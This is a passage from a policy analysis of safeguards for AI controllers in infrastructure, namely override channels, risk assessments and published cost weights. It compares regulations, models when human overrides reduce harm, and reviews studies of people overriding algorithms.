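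| AI Act, emergency dispatch | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Required, including a way to stop the system | Required of the provider, and of many deployers | Not required; entry in the European database |
| Montana's bill as introduced | Nobody, because the text changed | Return to human control in a reasonable time | A tested policy, with no explicit deadline before deployment | Not required |
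| Montana's act as passed | Operators of facilities controlled by critical AI, since April 2025 | Not required | Not required; policy follows deployment | Not required |
| Guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC and partners | Nobody; available since December 2025 | Recommended, with a fallback | Recommended | Not recommended |
| Concept note by Sheh and Stanley | Nobody; profile in preparation | Fail-safe operation, but no general human override | Testing planned as a topic | Not mentioned |
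| New York's order | Electric, gas and water utilities, since September 2026 | None reported | None reported | Inventory of uses only |
| NERC's transmission standard | Grid companies, already in force | Instructions from transmission operators | None specific to learned controllers | Not required |

None of these instruments requires an operator to publish a controller's weights and penalties, which makes published cost specifications the least required of the safeguards. The AI Act comes closest, because it requires providers to explain in their technical documentation what a system optimises. European legislators could require a public summary of that explanation without making providers prepare a new document.

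Human override has broader support, but the binding rules leave out details that determine whether it works. The AI Act requires a way to stop the system but sets no time limit. NERC's standard establishes who must obey an instruction but doesn't mention how a company will get its learned controller to comply. Montana's abandoned bill would have required operators to test a policy for running a facility without AI, and it would be useful to add a similar duty to both the AI Act and NERC's standard.

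Outside these AI rules, the law requires AEMO to publish urgent changes to its Western Australian dispatch algorithm. A city could include a similar requirement in its next contract for traffic signals.

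## The argument for requiring all three safeguards, and its weak points

A city that wanted an override channel, a risk assessment and a published cost specification in its next contract for traffic signals would have to explain why they are worth the expense. The case for requiring all of them rests on five premises:

1. Testing leaves some failures undiscovered.
2. People can detect some of those failures in time and correct them.
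3. Hazards differ from one domain to another, so general tests miss some of them.
4. Cost weights decide who bears harm, and the people affected have a claim to know them.
5. The safeguards cost less than the harm they prevent.

An override channel is worth requiring only if testing misses failures that people can correct. Risk assessments for each domain are useful because general tests miss hazards. The case for publishing cost specifications depends mainly on the claim about cost weights. If people could not correct a particular controller's mistakes, that would weaken the case for an override channel but not for the other two safeguards.

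### Which premises are well supported

Testing leaves some failures undiscovered. A controller can run for 30,000 hours without a failure and still be unreliable in storms, because those hours include few storms. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), on human oversight, rejects the common assumption that automated systems will meet only the conditions their designers expected. Its example is a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla in autopilot mode failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. It also warns that a system may keep control in an unfamiliar situation even when it registers high uncertainty. Supervisors therefore can't rely on the controller to hand over control in such situations.

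The premise about domains is also strong, because a test for switching actions that overload a power line would reveal nothing about children waiting at a crossing. It is less certain what share of hazards a specialised assessment finds, since nobody can count the ones it misses.

The premise about cost weights combines a fact with a moral claim. The fact is easy to establish, since a difference of €10 in €1,000 was enough to put a whole power shortage on one district. The moral claim is that people who are made worse off for others' benefit should be able to find out why and object. A company could reply that residents can complain about the results without seeing the weights, but a pattern in the results takes time to appear. Even if a fair rule chose one of two districts at random in each shortage, there would be a one in eight chance that the same district lost power in all of the first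 four. Residents would need many more power cuts to be confident that the rule was unfair, whereas they could see this in the weights before the first one.

The premise about cost has the least evidence. In Mushkani's building simulation, two more hours of comfort for older people took only 77 kilowatt-hours, but that figure excludes the wages of anyone standing by to intervene. Publishing documents that already exist is cheap, although it can be expensive if a power station uses them to raise its price. Whether human override is worth its cost depends on how well people do it.

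### When overrides prevent more harm than they cause

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They point out that people who oversee a system can introduce errors of their own, so a fair test has to count both the failures that people correct and the good decisions that they spoil. An override channel reduces harm overall only if

$$p\,c\,H>(1-p)\,m\,h.$$

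Here $p$ is the share of the controller's decisions that are failures, $c$ is the share of those failures that people catch in time, and $H$ is the harm they avoid each time. The remaining share of decisions, $1-p$, are sound, $m$ is the share of those that people mistakenly override, and $h$ is the average harm from each mistake.

Suppose two control rooms each supervise a grid controller that makes 10,000 decisions a year. The first has a mediocre controller and alert operators. The second has a much better controller, but its operators have grown used to success and catch fewer failures.

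| | First control room | Second control room |
|---|---|---|
| Failures a year | 20 | 1 |
| Share caught in time | 50% | 20% |
| Harm avoided by each catch | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| **Harm avoided a year** | **€2,000,000** | **€40,000** |
| Sound decisions mistakenly overridden | 1%, or about 100 | 1%, or about 100 |
| Harm from each mistaken override | €2,000 | €2,000 |
| **Harm caused a year** | **about €200,000** | **about €200,000** |

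Overrides save about €1.8 million a year in the first control room and lose about €160,000 in the second. To break even, the second room's operators would have to cut mistaken overrides from 1% to 0.2% of sound decisions. The formula also leaves out wages. Staffing one desk around the clock takes about five people, and if each costs €100,000 a year, the first company's savings easily cover the expense.

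In the first room, only 10 of about 110 overrides are correct, but each failure the operators catch prevents as much loss as 100 mistaken overrides cause. A low success rate is therefore weak evidence against an override channel when failures do much more damage than false alarms.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a signal detection problem, in which people must distinguish real signals from noise. An operator who intervenes more readily usually catches more failures but also overrides more sound decisions. Suppose the second company urges its operators to step in more often, and they catch 40% of failures but override 3% of sound decisions. The harm avoided rises to €80,000 and the harm caused to €600,000. Better information would help more, such as readings from a separate sensor that let operators recognise a fault without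 becoming more suspicious of everything else.

A mistaken override can also cause a disaster. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators misread their instruments as showing too much water and shut off pumps that the automatic safety system had started. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

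If one in 50 of the first control room's mistaken overrides were of this kind and caused an extra €1 million of damage, the average harm from a mistaken override would rise to €22,000 and the total to about €2.2 million a year, more than the overrides save. A tested fallback state is valuable because it keeps the harm from a mistaken override small.

### Experiments on human overrides

Much of the recent evidence on how well people override algorithms comes from American bail hearings, where judges set the terms of a defendant's release before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to use relevant information that the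 algorithm lacked more than other judges did, and to overreact less to striking events. If control rooms are similar, choosing and training the right operators could matter more than providing an override.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that is more favourable to human judgement. The trial used a fixed scoring formula that recommended either cash bail or release on a signature. When judges saw the recommendation, they departed from it in 232 of 948 cases, rejecting 48% of the recommendations for cash bail but only 11% of those for release. The formula alone tended to do worse than the judges, partly because it recommended cash bail for more people who would not have committed a crime if released. But showing judges the recommendation did not make their decisions more accurate.

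These findings are compatible because people can improve on an algorithm only if it makes mistakes they can recognise. A judge might therefore do better than a crude formula and worse than a good one. This also fits the two control rooms, where overrides were worthwhile only with the weaker controller.

Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, looked for human knowledge that an algorithm lacked. They analysed records from a randomised trial at Georgia State University, where software flagged students at risk and five advisers held 5,269 meetings with them. They tested whether the advisers' choices were related to students' later results in ways that the algorithm's data could not explain. They found this relationship for five types of intervention, and estimate that about two-thirds of all interventions were plausibly based on such knowledge. In their notes,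 the advisers mentioned money problems and personal circumstances that they had learned about by talking to students.

That resembles the case of the grid operator who learned about a damaged insulator from a phone call. But "plausibly" is an important qualification, because passing the statistical test is necessary for expertise but does not prove it. The advisers could also talk to a student several times over a term, while a grid operator may have ten minutes.

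People may also misunderstand what supervising a system involves. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants had to oversee an AI system that graded students' tests, and most began by grading all the tests themselves. They later proposed focusing on the tests the system seemed most likely to have misgraded, such as those it gave no points or full points. An operator who recalculated a grid controller's every action would soon fall behind, so training should cover which decisions to check as well as how to check them.

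The study closest to disaster response is *Between Compliance and Complexity* (2026), which analysed how dispatchers used a program that assigns ambulances to medical emergencies. They relied on it less as events became more complex. This would be good if the program makes most of its mistakes in complex events, but people may make more mistakes in them too. The published summary doesn't report any effect on patients, so it doesn't show whether the dispatchers' choices were better.

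None of these studies tested people who override a controller on a live grid or road network. Leyli-abadi and colleagues explain that GridOptions users choose every action themselves, so the system provides little evidence about overrides. Even for courts, research on why judges override recommendations, and why some judges use them better than others, is still in its infancy, according to the review *Man and machine* (2026). People can therefore correct some failures in some settings, but a company should not assume that this holds in its own control room.

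### How the safeguards depend on one another

Each of the three safeguards could be useful alone, but the case for requiring them together is that each supplies something the others need.

For example, the published cost function for the learned signal controller beside the school counts vehicle delay but leaves out pedestrians, so the assessors know to test how long children wait. They find that some children wait several minutes, so they set an alarm for waits of 90 seconds. They also check that the fixed-time plan gives a walk signal in every cycle and can take over safely. When the alarm sounds on a busy afternoon, the engineer knows what has probably gone wrong and has a tested plan to switch to.

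Without the cost specification, the assessors might have tested only the traffic. The engineer would have had no threshold without the assessment, and might have switched to a plan with the same fault. With both documents but no override channel, the city's staff would have understood the danger but been unable to act on it that afternoon. In the expected-harm formula, better alarms raise the share of failures that people catch, and a tested fallback lowers the harm from their mistakes.

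Engineers can then use the records of overrides to correct the assessment and the cost function.

This is a good argument for designing the safeguards together, but a weaker one for a law that requires all three everywhere. A small controller that adjusts one pump within fixed limits may need only a short assessment and an off switch, and residents would learn very little from its published cost function.

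### Three layers with the same blind spot

Because the safeguards rely on one another, they can also share a mistake. Suppose the assessment, the readers of the cost specification and the human supervisor each miss 10% of hazards. If their misses are independent, only 1 hazard in 1,000 gets past all three ($0.1^3=0.001$).

Now suppose that 5% of hazards are invisible to all three. Each layer still misses 10% overall, so it must miss about 5.3% of the remaining hazards. If $b$ is the share in the blind spot and $q$ is the share of other hazards that each layer misses, the chance that a hazard gets past all three is

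$$b+(1-b)\,q^3=0.05+0.95\times0.053^3\approx0.0501.$$

About 50 hazards in 1,000 now get through instead of one. Testing the layers separately would not reveal the difference, because each still misses 10% of hazards. The usual improvements would hardly help either, because 50 in 1,000 would get through even if every layer caught all the hazards outside the blind spot.

The search program that missed a district that sent no calls after the flood shows how such a blind spot could arise. Its assessors might test it on records of past emergency calls, and its supervisor might watch a map of calls. The published cost function rewards finding people quickly, which seems reasonable to anyone who does not know that the phone masts have failed.

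Similarly, two days before the accident at Three Mile Island, workers accidentally left valves closed after a routine test. The closed valves blocked the backup water supply. No indicator in the control room showed their position, so the mistake stayed hidden from the people who could have corrected it.

The remedy is to give the safeguards different sources of information. A separate assessment team could use a list of care homes instead of call records, and the supervisor could ask local staff about districts where calls have dropped. Publishing the cost specification can add what residents know, but only if some of them read it.

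### The cost of delay

If a learned controller is better than the system it replaces, delaying it also causes harm. Suppose a new signal controller would prevent four serious injuries a year, and an assessment delays it by six months. The delay allows two injuries that the controller would have prevented. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the controller has a flaw that would cause 40 injuries, and the assessment has a 50% chance of finding it. The assessment then prevents two injuries on average, the same number that the delay allows. It would be clearly worthwhile if the flaw were twice as likely, but if the flaw were half as likely, it would prevent only one injury on average and do more harm than good.

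This objection is correct, and advocates of safety rules should take it more seriously than they often do. A regulator has a reason to delay too long, because people can see the victims of a faulty controller but can't identify those whom a delayed one would have saved. The best reply is to shorten the delay where the risk is low. A city could publish the cost specification and start with a few junctions that have good fallbacks while the assessors finish their work on the rest.

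Human involvement can also slow a controller that is already running. EDPS cites a warning by Rebecca Crootof and colleagues that in some combined systems "human slowness roadblocks algorithmic speed". This happened when Waymo's taxis waited for confirmation during the San Francisco power cut. The delay is a strong argument against requiring approval for every action, but a weaker one against a channel that people use only when they need to take control.

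### Blame without control

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an accident despite having had little control over it. Blaming the nearest operator protects the reputation of the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

One of her cases is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software misidentified the pedestrian, and the car's own safety features, including automatic braking, did not work while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver was looking down shortly before the crash. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Early headlines about Three Mile Island also blamed human error, but the operators had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank and had to infer it from another tank that gave misleading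 information.

A law that requires a named supervisor could make this worse by giving every company somebody to blame. The threat of blame can also discourage people from intervening. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. The results are consistent with judges feeling safer from blame when they have a recommendation to point to. A grid operator who follows the controller has similar protection, which they lose if they override it and are wrong.

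The reply is to make responsibility depend on control, as Sterz and colleagues do. A law could require the company to provide working equipment, enough staff and timely information. Investigators could blame an operator only if the records showed that the operator had all of these and still failed to act.

Such a rule would protect operators better in court than in the news. Elish suggests that moral crumple zones tend to form soon after a widely reported accident, before a full inquiry. A blackout or a crash would be widely reported. Companies and regulators could help by waiting to name a cause until investigators have examined the design, the staffing and the operator's actions.

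### Oversight as an excuse for a poor system

Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) says that keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default in American policy on government AI. Ben Green had already criticised this approach in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), a survey of 41 policies. Green argues that people often cannot provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies can make a faulty system look acceptable while the agency that chose it avoids responsibility.

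Britain's school exams in 2020 show the danger of advisers who appear to provide oversight but cannot correct the system. As EDPS recounts, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help with a review, it faced non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

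Green would instead require an agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and to submit that justification to public review. This is a better rule than only requiring a supervisor. A company that wanted to use a grid controller would have to measure how many of its failures operators catch and how often they override sound decisions before counting them as a safeguard. If the operators performed badly, the company would have to find another way to control the risk or keep the controller out of service.

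The objection also applies to the three safeguards together. A company could install an override button, file an assessment and publish a formula, then present the controller as safe because it has all three. A regulator can guard against this by asking for results, such as a drill in which operators took control in time.

### Better design instead of late intervention

Santoro, a professor of management who writes about crisis response, thinks effort spent on human override is misplaced. Santoro's *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don’t?* describes a dispatch program that sends too many police to minority neighbourhoods. Correcting its recommendations one at a time would leave the cause in place, so its developers should change the training data and the goals. Santoro also argues that if officers use consistent clues to decide which white van deserves attention,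 developers should build those clues into the program that looks for suspicious vehicles.

Santoro's argument is right about recurring faults, such as the long waits at the school crossing. It also strengthens the case for the other two safeguards, since Santoro calls for realistic tests before deployment and treats the choice between competing goals as a policy decision that needs democratic accountability.

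But developers can include only the clues they know about. After the field crew's phone call, they could add an input for damaged insulators, but the next call might be about a fire under a different line. Even when they know what to change, retraining and testing take time, and somebody has to run the process until the new version is ready.

Better design changes how much an override channel is worth. The second control room lost money on overrides because its controller failed only once a year. If each of those failures were a regional blackout costing €5 million, catching a fifth of them would save €1 million a year on average, and the overrides would be worthwhile. A company that improves its controller therefore needs to know whether the remaining failures are small or are rare disasters that its tests did not include.
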